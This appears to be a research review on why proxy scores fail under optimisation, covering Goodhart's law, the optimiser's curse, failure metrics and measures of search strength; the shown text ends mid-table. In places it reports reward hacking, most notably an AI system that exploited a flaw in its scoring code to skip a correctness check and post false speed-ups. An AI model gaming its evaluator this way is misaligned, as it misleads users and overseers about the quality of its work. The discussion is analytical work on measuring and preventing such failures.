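# What makes a proxy fail under optimisation, the objective or the strength of the search? Controlled comparisons in black-box optimisation

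## The question and the ideas it rests on

Optimisation by proxy is the search for good solutions using a stand-in score. People use it when measuring what they want would take too long or cost too much. Drug designers rank molecules by a computed estimate of how well they bind to a protein. Engineers rank designs with a quick approximation of a slow simulation, and developers of language models rank answers with a learned score of their quality. This often works. When it fails, the search returns solutions that score well but are poor by the standard that matters. The cause may be the score, how strongly the search optimised it, or both.

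In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combines a language model with evolutionary search (repeated rounds of variation and selection) to write faster programs for graphics processors. Outside analysts could not verify the speed-ups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then admitted its system had exploited a memory flaw in the scoring code, which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. A program that avoids this check can record a fast time while computing the wrong result, which leaves its user worse off than the slower program would.

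When a search exploits a flaw in the score, one can change the score or search less. Sakana AI changed the score. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* introduces a stricter benchmark with more varied test conditions. Another team might have kept the old evaluation code and searched less, reasoning that a few dozen attempts would probably never have found the exploit. Finding out which repair does more would require running both versions of the score at several strengths of search, and the post-mortem of a single failure does not include those runs.

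### Target, proxy and search

A black-box optimiser proposes candidates and receives only their scores, without the formula or gradient behind them. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides a test bed for such optimisers based on aircraft wing design. The optimiser submits 38 numbers that describe a wing and receives either a ratio of lift to drag or a notice that the simulation failed.

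The target is the quantity we want to be high. In WingBench, it is the lift-to-drag ratio from a detailed airflow simulation, which takes about 30 processor-core hours on average. The proxy is the score the optimiser gets instead of the target. In WingBench, it is a learned model's prediction, which takes about a second. What counts as the target is partly a choice, because the simulation stands in for a real wing, and someone with a wind tunnel would treat the simulation as a proxy.

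The objective is the function the optimiser maximises, and in nearly every case below it is a proxy. *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (2026) gives a small example, also from aerodynamics. The target for a wing section is lift divided by drag, and the proxy is lift alone. An optimiser that maximises lift can keep recommending high-lift shapes past the true optimum, because its score does not penalise drag.

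Search strength is how hard the optimiser selects on the proxy. It depends on the optimiser's budget (the number of candidates it may score), its algorithm, or both. WingBench allows 4,096 predictions, which take little compute, and 32 simulations per run. The simplest search is best-of-n, which draws n candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One informal convention counts a search through 2ᵏ random samples as k bits of optimisation, so 4,096 random draws make 12 bits. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* objects that most searches are very different from random sampling, and that a long search may just be inefficient and never reach an extreme result.

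Proxy fragility is the degree to which a proxy stops tracking the target on the solutions that optimising it selects. A proxy can be accurate on ordinary candidates and still be fragile. In *Online Surrogate Repair*, Feng, Torr and Andreis (2026) gave a learned proxy 32 extra measurements of the target in each of 40 artificial design problems and varied only the rule for choosing what to measure. Random choice and a rule aimed at the proxy's overall uncertainty improved its average accuracy most, but they reduced the search's shortfall from the best design by only 0.05 and 0.06 on a normalised scale. The shortfall came from a handful of false peaks, where the proxy rated poor designs highly. Two rules that measured the designs with the most promising predictions cut it by more than 0.4 and left average accuracy about where it was.

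A large error does not by itself make a proxy fragile. If a proxy equals the target plus a constant, every score is wrong, but the ranking is perfect and selection does no harm, however strong it is. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) therefore treats trust in a learned proxy as a relationship between a model, a task and a deployment, one that retraining or a shift in the data can invalidate.

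### Goodhart's law and the optimiser's curse

The general idea behind this question is Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that need very different amounts of search. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an inexact score selects noise along with quality. Any such selection causes the effect, and more selection makes it larger. Extremal Goodhart needs strong search, or at least a search that reaches unusual candidates, because the proxy holds in the ordinary range and fails outside it, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. Causal Goodhart comes from intervening on the system, as when a teacher alters the grades, and needs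 little search. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own aims, and even weak selection by that agent can redirect someone else's selection on the metric toward those aims.

A black-box search against a fixed score mostly runs into the regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart failure. Sakana AI's exploit is arguably closer to the example of the altered grades. When a candidate can easily reach the scoring code, limiting the number of candidates gives little protection.

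Decision analysts call the regressional mechanism the optimiser's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst's estimate of each is right on average, with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so the analyst who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. This happens because the option with the highest estimate tends to be one that the analyst has overestimated. The effect grows with the number of options, and among a hundred such options the highest estimate averages about 2.5. The choice does no harm in this example, because every option is equally good, but the analyst's expectation is wrong. The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart, and this pattern still held after Smith and Winkler corrected their simulated figures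 in 2007.

Better estimates reduce the winner's curse but don't eliminate it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that large spurious benefits can appear even when all the usual reassurances are in place: an accurate and well-calibrated model of the right form, randomised historical data, and separate samples for fitting and evaluation.

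### Two simple answers, and a product

One view is that a bad proxy fails under any optimiser, so the score needs fixing. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) supports this view with two tasks, designing structures that pass a chosen band of frequencies and structures that block one. One set of runs scored every candidate with a fast learned model, and another used an accurate solver. The solver runs produced the largest share of good designs in both tasks. The learned model did much worse on structures that block a band, perhaps because structures that pass one are more common in the design space. Because the experiment changed the objective and kept the same kind of search, those failures can be attributed to the learned model. However, the experiment doesn't show whether a gentler search on the same model would have avoided them.

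The rival view is that any imperfect proxy fails if one pushes hard enough, and that the remedy is to optimise less hard. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) provides the theoretical basis for this view. It defines a proxy as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies (rules for acting that may include chance), an imperfect proxy meets this condition only if either it or the true reward is constant. Every other imperfect proxy therefore allows some change of policy that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, but the theorem does not establish whether a given search will make that change.

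Some searches do not fail at the strengths people have tried. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026) ranked molecules by docking, a computed estimate of how well a molecule fits a protein. Docking is a very imperfect proxy, and in two of their campaigns only 17% of the molecules they tested bound well enough to count as hits. Yet when they went from a library of 7 million molecules to one of 2.6 billion, some 370 times as many, the best find bound at least 14 times more tightly in laboratory tests. The comparison is not well controlled, because the two campaigns docked against different structures of the receptor, the small library contributed only 34 tested molecules, and chemists filtered and inspected the top of each list before ordering anything.

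In *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024), by contrast, a generator was free to build any molecule that scored well in docking. It produced fatty, carbon-heavy molecules, which tend to stick to many proteins and dissolve poorly. Their docking scores were excellent but had no practical meaning. This was a single run on a different protein, meant only as a demonstration, but the contrast suggests that which candidates a search can reach matters as well as how many.

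A third answer is that the damage is a product of the proxy's flaws and the strength of the search. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the simplest version, in which the proxy is the target plus independent noise. The wasted part of the gain is then (1 − ρ²) times the gain on the proxy, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target. A tenth of the proxy gain is wasted when ρ² is 0.9, and half when ρ² is 0.5, so strengthening the search adds more waste when the proxy is worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar idea in words, in which the score compresses away part of what matters and the optimiser amplifies the weaknesses this leaves.

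In the simple noise model, the target rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Explaining cases in which optimisation makes the target worse also requires considering the shape of the error distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses results in which the outcome of very strong search depends on the distributions' tails, meaning how often extreme values occur. If extreme target values are more common than extreme errors, optimising the proxy stays useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, strong search first becomes useless and then harmful. The proofs cover particular families of distributions, but they show that a correlation measured on ordinary candidates is not enough to predict the result of a strong search.

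### Why one curve cannot decide

Studies in this field usually take one proxy, raise the budget, and plot the target, which often climbs for a while and then drops. All three answers are consistent with that curve. They differ in what they predict for a better proxy, which a curve for one proxy can't test. If the proxy is the cause, a better one would have prevented the drop at the same budget. If any imperfect proxy eventually fails, a better one would only have delayed the drop. If the factors multiply, a better one would have made the drop shallower.

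Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, supplies a model small enough to calculate exactly. There are five possible outputs, each with a fixed probability and a true reward between zero and one. Proxy A overrates two rare, mediocre outputs. Proxy B overrates the commonest output, which is worthless. Under best-of-n, Wahi's probabilities give these expected true rewards:

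| Candidates drawn | Target under proxy A | Target under proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The effect of searching harder depends here on the proxy. Going from one draw to eight raises the target by 0.37 under proxy A and lowers it by 0.31 under proxy B. Anyone who saw only the column for proxy A would blame the search and advise stopping at eight draws, whereas the column for proxy B looks like the result of a bad score.

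Changing the search algorithm doesn't make a single curve enough to identify the cause either. Wahi also ran a restricted search that can shift the output probabilities in only one direction and by a limited amount. At its strongest setting, it ends at 0.60 under proxy A, well above the collapse, because it cannot concentrate on the rarest output. Under proxy B it ends at 0.04. The restriction protects against a proxy error far from where the search starts, but not against one nearby. An example with five made-up outputs can't show how often real proxies resemble A or B, but it does show that one column of results is not enough to identify the cause.

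Comparing search strategies at only one budget gives weak evidence, because their ranking can change with the budget. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three strategies for evolving programs on five tasks, varying the number of starting points and iterations over a grid. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one starting point was the best with forty.

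### Searching and scoring as separate terms

The same ambiguity affects systems that automate research, where AI agents propose ideas, run experiments and keep whatever scores best. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, proposes describing such a system by eight components, including the policy that controls the search and the evaluator that scores the results. Keeping these two separate matters because a gain can come from either, and a leaderboard does not show which. Running the same agents with the same tools many times instead of once, and keeping the best attempt, raises the score with no change in the design. An evaluator that is easier to fool also raises the score.

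Some systems change both the objective and the strength of the search as they run. *Janus* (2026), for instance, revises its proxy during the search using real outcomes, while other systems keep theirs fixed, so its results necessarily mix the effects of the two factors.

Akhbari presents a notation with no experiment, but applies the optimiser's curse to this setting as the "overfitting tax". The more attempts a system ranks, the more likely the evaluator is to overstate the quality of the top one. In an evolutionary search, every attempt scored along the way counts, so spreading a budget over more generations does not necessarily reduce this risk.

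## Choosing what to measure as failure

An evaluator can overstate the quality of the top candidate even when the search has not moved to a worse one. The search can also move to a worse candidate whose score is close to its true quality. Whether stronger search did harm in a given run can therefore depend on whether the outcome measured is the error in the score or the true quality of the candidate.

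### Four comparisons of proxy and target

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines the main options. It studies the search for good settings of a learning algorithm, where the proxy is the error on validation data and the target is the error on new data, estimated on a separate test set. Its formulas use errors, where lower is better, while the table below uses scores, where higher is better.

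Suppose a search has scored the candidates x₁ to xₜ. Let p(x) be the proxy score of candidate x and q(x) its target score. The leader Lₜ is the candidate with the highest proxy score so far, which the search would return if it stopped at step t.

| Measure at step t | Formula | Name in hyperparameter tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | p(Lₜ) − q(Lₜ) | meta-overfitting |
| Decline from peak | highest q(Lₛ) for s ≤ t, minus q(Lₜ) | overtuning |
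| Regret against the best candidate seen | highest q(xₛ) for s ≤ t, minus q(Lₜ) | trajectory test regret |
| Regret against the best possible candidate | highest q(x) for any x, minus q(Lₜ) | oracle test regret |

If each score is one minus the error, the gap equals test error minus validation error, and the decline equals the current test error minus the lowest test error of any leader so far. The gap makes sense only if the proxy and target share a scale, but the other three measures need only target scores.

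The decline compares the current leader with earlier leaders. The regret against the best candidate seen also counts candidates that never led because the proxy scored them too low. The decline therefore can't exceed this regret, and this regret can't exceed the regret against the best possible candidate. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* defines both kinds of regret as the best target score in a pool of candidates minus the target score of the candidate the proxy ranks highest. The pool can be a few hundred draws or the whole design space.

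To compare tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide the decline by the largest improvement any leader made over the first one. A relative decline of 0.1 means the search has lost a tenth of its gain, and a value of 1 or more means it has lost all of it. The ratio is unstable when the gain is tiny. If the best leader improved on the first by only 0.002, a decline of 0.002 counts as a total loss. Schneider and colleagues therefore left out runs that improved by less than 0.001, about 38.5% of the total, so their relative figures cover only searches that helped at some point.

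### One search, several verdicts

Imagine a search that scores six candidates out of 100, in a space where the best possible candidate has a target score of 90.

| Step | Proxy score of new candidate | Target score of new candidate | Leader | Gap | Decline | Regret, best seen | Regret, best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 70 | 45 | 2 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
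| 3 | 62 | 84 | 2 | 25 | 0 | 39 | 45 |
| 4 | 72 | 60 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 24 | 30 |
| 5 | 74 | 80 | 5 | −6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 6 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 18 |

The gap is largest at step 2, where it reaches 25, but the target has risen from 40 to 45, so there is no decline. At step 6 the gap is only 4, but the target has fallen by 8. The best leader had gained 40 points over the first, so the relative decline is 8/40, or 0.2.

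Step 3 is a different kind of failure. The search finds a candidate with a true value of 84 but rejects it because its proxy score of 62 is below the leader's 70. The gap and the decline stay the same, while the regret against the best candidate seen rises from 0 to 39.

Whether searching on from step 2 to step 6 did harm depends on the measure. The gap shrank from 25 to 4, which suggests that the proxy became more trustworthy. The decline rose from 0 to 8, which suggests that the search went too far, yet the returned solution improved by 27 points. Schneider and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data. In one common set-up, drawing a fresh validation split for each candidate widened the gap but reduced both the decline and the regret against the best candidate seen.

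### Why a gap need not mean a decline

A new candidate takes the lead only by beating the old leader's proxy score, so the leader's proxy score never falls. If a later leader has a lower target score than an earlier one, the gap grows by the fall in the target plus the rise in the proxy. Between steps 5 and 6, the target fell by 8 and the proxy rose by 2, so the gap grew by 10.

The target therefore cannot decline if the gap is the same for every leader, whether or not it is zero. But a zero gap for the final leader alone does not rule out a decline. If candidate 6 had been worth exactly 76, its gap would have been zero, and the target would still have fallen by 4 from candidate 5, which the proxy had scored too low. This is why the proof by Schneider and colleagues requires a non-zero gap for the current leader or an earlier one.

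A growing gap between proxy and target is not enough to show failure, because the target may still be improving. In one counterexample, the validation error falls from 0.30 to 0.20 and the test error falls from 0.40 to 0.35, so the gap widens from 0.10 to 0.15 even though the new setting is better. The target declines only if the gap grows by more than the proxy score does, which on average never happens in the simple noise model.

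The gap also says nothing about good candidates that the proxy scored too low. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* splits regret into three terms:

q(b) − q(L) = [q(b) − p(b)] + [p(b) − p(L)] + [p(L) − q(L)]

Here b is the best candidate in the pool and L is the leader. The last bracket is the gap, and the middle one is never positive, because the leader has the highest proxy score. At step 6 the terms are 22, −14 and 4, which add up to the regret of 12. Most of this regret came from the low score given to candidate 3. In one of the paper's experiments, a search that used a biased model without checking it had a predicted result of 0.43 and an actual result of 0.34. That gap was 22% of the target's range, but the regret was 38%.

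Average accuracy cannot replace any of these measures. Suppose that half of 1,000 candidates are worth 1 and the other half are worth 0, and that a proxy scores them all correctly except for one worthless candidate, which it scores at 1.1. The proxy has an R² of about 0.995, but a search that finds its highest-scoring candidate returns the worthless one.

### Small changes to the solution or the evaluator

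A solution can have an excellent target score that nobody can reproduce. In *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization*, Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cake recipe that professionals develop with exact measurements and people at home bake with rough ones in uneven ovens. If q(x) is the quality of a solution x and δ is a small change to it, one can measure the average loss, q(x) − E[q(x + δ)], or the worst loss, q(x) minus the lowest q(x + δ) for any change up to a chosen size. Kinnunen and colleagues instead look for the solution that tolerates the largest change before its quality drops below an acceptable threshold.

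Suppose that the worst small change would lower candidate 5 in the search above from 80 to 50, and candidate 6 from 72 to 70. Step 6 was then a decline of 8 for someone who can reproduce the design exactly, but an improvement of 20 for someone who must plan for the worst small change.

One can also keep the solution and change the evaluator. The loss is then p(x) − p′(x), where p′ is the same kind of evaluator, rebuilt, for instance, from another random starting point. If a retrained proxy gives candidate 5 a score of 73 and candidate 6 a score of 64, the losses are 1 and 12, and candidate 6 probably owed its lead to chance in training. A small loss is weaker evidence that a score is accurate, because both versions can learn the same error from the same data. Candidate 2 might score 69 after retraining and still be overrated by 24 points.

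In *Overconfident Oracles*, Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) show that changing the scoring model can change how methods rank. They compared 12 methods for designing biological sequences, using learned models to score the designs. When they retrained the scoring model for a fluorescent protein with five random seeds, three different methods took first place. Changing the model's architecture moved one method from last place to second.

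### Where the target score comes from

All the measures except the change of evaluator require target scores. A study can measure these scores for a few selected solutions or use one of four substitutes.

Held-out data, which the search never uses, show whether a solution merely fits the quirks of the validation sample. They usually come from the same source as the validation data, so they share any bias in collection or labelling.

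A finer simulation can expose solutions that exploit a coarse one, but it doesn't test the assumptions the two share. In *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem*, Tang (2026) re-scored shapes on a finer grid to catch such solutions, but every grid relied on the same unproven counting rule.

Molecule designers often call an independent evaluator's score a control score. Independence is a matter of degree, since two models with different architectures may have been trained on the same measurements. The evaluator can also fail on the unusual candidates that a strong search produces. Surana and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement among their evaluators to poor predictions outside the training data.

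The remaining option is a task whose target is known exactly. For one DNA task in the study by Surana and colleagues, the data cover all 65,536 eight-letter sequences, so no learned judge is needed. An experimenter can also invent the target. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models (learned scores for a language model's answers) on data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each in turn as the target and the others as proxies. Such tasks may be unrealistic, however. Small enumerable spaces may lack the strange candidates found in large ones, and randomly flipped labels may not resemble human mistakes.

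When the target is known, the same search can be run directly on it, and Wen and colleagues use that result as a stand-in for the best possible one. They divide the target gain from optimising the proxy by the target gain from optimising the target with identical settings. If the six candidates above were random draws, a search on the target would have returned candidate 3. Measuring gains from the first candidate, the ratio is (72 − 40)/(84 − 40), or about 0.73. Both runs use the same search, so the missing 27% comes from the objective at that search strength.

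Noise in the target measurement can also bias the decline and both regrets, because all three are measured from a maximum. Noise inflates that maximum (the optimiser's curse), so a decline can appear even when the leaders are equally good. Finding the peak with one half of the test data and measuring the decline with the other half removes the bias.

### Why the judge must stay out of the search

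A judge is informative as long as its errors don't affect which solution is chosen. Once its scores influence that choice, the search favours candidates that the judge overrates, and the judge becomes part of the proxy. Using the judge indirectly, to pick a stopping point, the best of several runs or the next version of the proxy, has the same effect.

*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* turns this into a rule that predictions may be used to choose what to try next, but only real measurements may support a conclusion. It constructs a two-candidate case where a procedure that counts predictions as measurements always certifies the worse candidate without making any real measurements.

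Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, apply this separation to AI agents that enter machine-learning competitions. They use one hidden set of data to guide the search, another to select the final entry, and the competition's test set to score it. When agents reported their own scores on changing splits of the data, test performance peaked early and then fell. With the fixed hidden sets it kept improving, even when the same set was used to guide the search and select the final entry. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent evaluation caused the earlier decline, and that the agents had not memorised the data. The selected entry still scored about 4 percentile points below the entry with the best test score, which is a regret against the best candidate seen. Some of that gap may be noise, since the same test set was used to identify the best entry and to score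 it.

Reusing an evaluator does not always cause visible damage. Bertran, Roth and Wu note in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) that researchers have tuned models against the same benchmarks for years, and that most of the gains carry over to fresh tests. But when they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. They could detect this gap only because the search had not used the held-out data.

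### Matching the measure to the decision

The gap is the right measure for deciding whether to believe a promised score. A company that budgets for a 20% saving needs to know whether it will get 20%, even if no other design would have done better.

The decline from peak matters most for deciding when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures it across separate training runs of increasing strength, as the true reward at full strength minus the highest true reward at any strength. This difference correlated highly with four other, more elaborate measures of the drop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports both the gap between proxy and target and the amount of optimisation at which the target peaks, so readers can judge how far to trust the proxy separately from when to stop.

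A team that can test a shortlist should check the regret against the best candidate seen. If this regret is large, the search has already found better candidates, and the team needs a better way to pick them. If it is small but the regret against the best possible candidate is large, re-ranking will not help much, and the team needs candidates that the search has not yet produced. Before manufacturing anything, the team should also check the loss under small changes to the design.

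To choose between complete set-ups, we need to compare the target scores of the solutions they return. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a procedure that tries one setting and gets a test error of 0.35, and another that tries ten, reaches 0.20 and then rises to 0.22. The longer search is the better choice, even though it is the only one whose result gets worse along the way. An experiment that compares objectives and search strengths should therefore use the final target score as its main outcome. Regret against the best possible candidate gives the same ranking, because within one task it equals a fixed number minus that score.

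## Setting and comparing search strength

An experiment that compares objectives and search strengths also needs searches that differ in strength. Researchers usually strengthen a search by raising its budget, but a larger budget does not always make a search stronger, and two algorithms with the same budget can select on the proxy to very different degrees.

### What makes a search stronger

The simplest way to set search strength is to vary the number of candidates. With best-of-n, one large sample can be reused for every smaller n. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws 8,192 answers per prompt from a language model and estimates whole curves by averaging over subsets of that pool. If N answers are sorted from lowest to highest proxy score, the i-th answer is the highest-scoring one in a random subset of size n with probability (i−1 choose n−1)/(N choose n). Weighting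 the target scores by these probabilities gives the expected target score at n without further runs. The top answer has a weight of n/N, so at n = 4,096 half of the estimate for each prompt depends on a single answer. Estimates at the largest values of n are therefore not very reliable.

Most other searches use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and their budget can be split between more starts and longer runs. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) analysed 52 runs in which a language model wrote and revised programs to control steel rolling. Half of the runs had found their best program by the fourth iteration. For the same total budget, runs of 10 to 20 iterations did about as well as the best split found in hindsight, while single iterations and runs of 30 did worse. Nobody knows the best split before searching, so Siboni and colleagues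 also tried a fixed schedule of many short runs and a few long ones. It needed 1.1 to 1.8 times as many iterations as the best restart rule to reach a given score. On a packing puzzle, *ROAR* (2026) reports an average gain of 18.9 points from dividing the same number of iterations differently among runs. The best stopping point ranged from 2 to 22 iterations, even between configurations working on the same problem.

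The choice of algorithm also affects search strength. Random search ignores earlier scores. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, samples candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes it towards the ones that scored well. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that is quick to evaluate to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next candidate. A language model can take the list of past attempts as input and propose an edit. These methods may also reach different kinds of solution at the same proxy score, which calls for a separate comparison.

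Keeping a search near its starting distribution also weakens it. A common method is to penalise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the starting one. Another is to pick at random from the top tenth of candidates instead of taking the best, so that no candidate becomes more than ten times as likely as it was at the start. A limit on the size of an edit gives no such guarantee. Wahi describes a prompt change that raised an automated judge's acceptance rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used terms the judge tended to accept, and the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

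### Scales of strength

The number of evaluations is easy to count, but it measures effort. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes measuring the result instead, by how often a random choice would do as well. If one random candidate in 1,000 has a proxy score at least as high as the solution's, the search has achieved log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Because this measure depends only on how the candidates rank, it can compare searches on proxies with different units.

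The scale ignores how much better one outcome is than the next, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) points out. It also depends on the default distribution. A molecule that is one in a million among random structures may be one in a hundred in a catalogue of existing drugs. Finally, a reference sample of 10,000 random candidates cannot distinguish results beyond about 13 bits, because nothing in the sample scores as high.

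For searches that learn as they go, Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, use a conversion. If a search with budget B reaches some threshold with probability P, then

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/B)

is the success rate per draw at which independent draws would do equally well. A search that reaches the threshold in half of its 100-evaluation runs has p ≈ 0.0069. If random candidates reach it once in 10,000 draws, each evaluation was worth about 69 random draws. The answer can change with the threshold, so it is worth calculating for more than one.

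For best-of-n there is also a formula for the divergence from the base distribution. Let u be the share of random candidates that the winner beats. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, which is log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/n for the winner, this comes to

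log n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The last column below assumes that proxy scores follow a normal distribution.

| Candidates drawn | Average share of random candidates that beat the winner | Divergence (nats) | Average proxy gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 3.62 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 5.91 | 3.24 |

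Going from 10 draws to 1,000 only about doubles the gain on the proxy, so an experiment should multiply its budget from one setting to the next. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that no method can gain more than σ√(2·KL) on the proxy if the proxy's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The slow growth is therefore not specific to best-of-n. At the three divergences in the table, the limit is 1.67, 2.69 and 3.44 standard deviations, and best-of-n comes close to it each time. This limit on the proxy does not determine how best-of-n and reinforcement learning compare in efficiency on the target.

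Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the divergence formula, which many studies have treated as exact, is an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws are made. The formula gives 5.91 nats for 1,000 draws and keeps growing as draws are added.

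Mroueh shows that the formula is exact if there are infinitely many possible outputs, no two outputs share a score, and the cumulative distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing. It is nearly exact if n²δ is far below 1, where n is the number of draws and δ is the probability of the most likely output. For 1,000 draws, this means that every output must have a probability far below one in a million.

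Tied scores complicate comparisons between objectives. Suppose one proxy is a finely graded score and another is a test that half of all candidates pass. With ten draws each, the divergence is 1.40 nats for the graded score and about 0.69 for the test. Further draws hardly strengthen selection on the test, because one of the first ten has almost certainly passed. Swapping one proxy for the other at a fixed n therefore changes the search strength along with the objective.

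Divergence has other limits as a measure of search strength. The formula covers best-of-n but not CMA-ES or Bayesian optimisation, whose output distributions rarely have a simple form. Divergence also doesn't reliably indicate whether a proxy will fail, since a search can move far from its start while the proxy stays accurate, and Wahi's proxy B failed close to the start.

### Equal budgets, unequal strength

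Even the budget is hard to equalise. *Auto-Alpha* (2026), which describes an agent system for financial research, notes that K runs of up to T iterations have a nominal budget of KT iterations, but the actual computation also depends on model calls, data operations and failed attempts.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, gave each method 24 hours of processor time to tune the training of a small language model. Random search completed 568 trials on average, and TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation, completed 317. But 56% of the random search trials ran out of memory and ended within seconds, compared with 11% of the TPE trials. That leaves about 250 working trials for random search and 280 for TPE. Random search reduced the error from about 0.991 to 0.987, and TPE reduced it to 0.977. A language model restricted to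 the same 14 settings almost never ran out of memory, but it changed them in tiny steps and ended at 0.990, worse than random search. The 24 hours did not include the time that language models spent composing their proposals, and counting it would have made the comparison less favourable to them.

A better starting point can also be mistaken for a stronger search. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, compared a language-model advisor with classical methods on eight datasets. The advisor's first evaluation was of a fixed default configuration, scored before the model had proposed anything. It gave a validation accuracy of 88.7%, compared with 83.7% for random search. When random search started from the same default, the advisor's lead was gone by the fifth evaluation, and by the twelfth the advisor was 0.37 percentage points behind.

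Hints in a prompt have a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves programs with language models, comes with a prompt full of expert advice on packing circles. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found that ShinkaEvolve reached the previously reported result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. They then gave every method a plain prompt and a budget of 20 dollars per problem. Independent samples from a language model, without evolution, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems. ShinkaEvolve was run only once on each problem, so that count could easily change if the runs were repeated.

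*Which Optimizer, At What Budget?* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2026) is the largest comparison of algorithms across budgets. It ran 20 optimisers on 106 software-engineering tasks, mostly software configuration and project management, with budgets of 30, 50, 100 and 200 evaluations and 20 repeats of each combination. At 30 and 50 evaluations, the overall winner was EZR, which tests candidates near the boundary between the best ones so far and the rest. At 100 and 200, it was differential evolution, which builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. The best optimiser changed as the budget grew on 58% of the tasks. Most head-to-head matches ended in statistical ties, so some of these changes mean little. Still, an optimiser chosen at one budget fell outside the leading group at another on up to half of the tasks.

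To compare tasks of different difficulty, Ganguly and Menzies score a method by how much of the gap it closes between random search at the same budget and the best achievable result. The median score for the winning methods rose from 31% at 30 evaluations to 75% at 200. The score ranks algorithms well at one budget, but it cannot measure search strength across budgets, because random search scores zero at every budget by definition, even though 200 random draws select harder than 30. Their tournament varied the algorithm and the budget and kept each task's objective fixed. It had no separate target, so it can show which methods optimise a score well but not whether doing so harms a target.

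### More starts or more iterations

Oved and colleagues held the language model, objective and evaluator fixed. They gave each of their three strategies 40 starts of 200 iterations per task, or 8,000 proposals, and used the recorded runs to calculate the expected best score for every smaller number of starts and iterations.

The best split depended on the strategy. In a task about scheduling work for language-model servers, with a tenth of the full budget, a strategy called EvoX did best with 4 starts of 196 iterations. OpenEvolve did best with 36 starts of 22. Any common split would have put one of them at a disadvantage. The number of starts also changed the ranking, as these expected best scores at 200 iterations show (higher is better):

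| Strategy | Data transfer, 1 start | Data transfer, 40 starts | Transaction scheduling, 1 start | Transaction scheduling, 40 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 4,255 | 4,386 |
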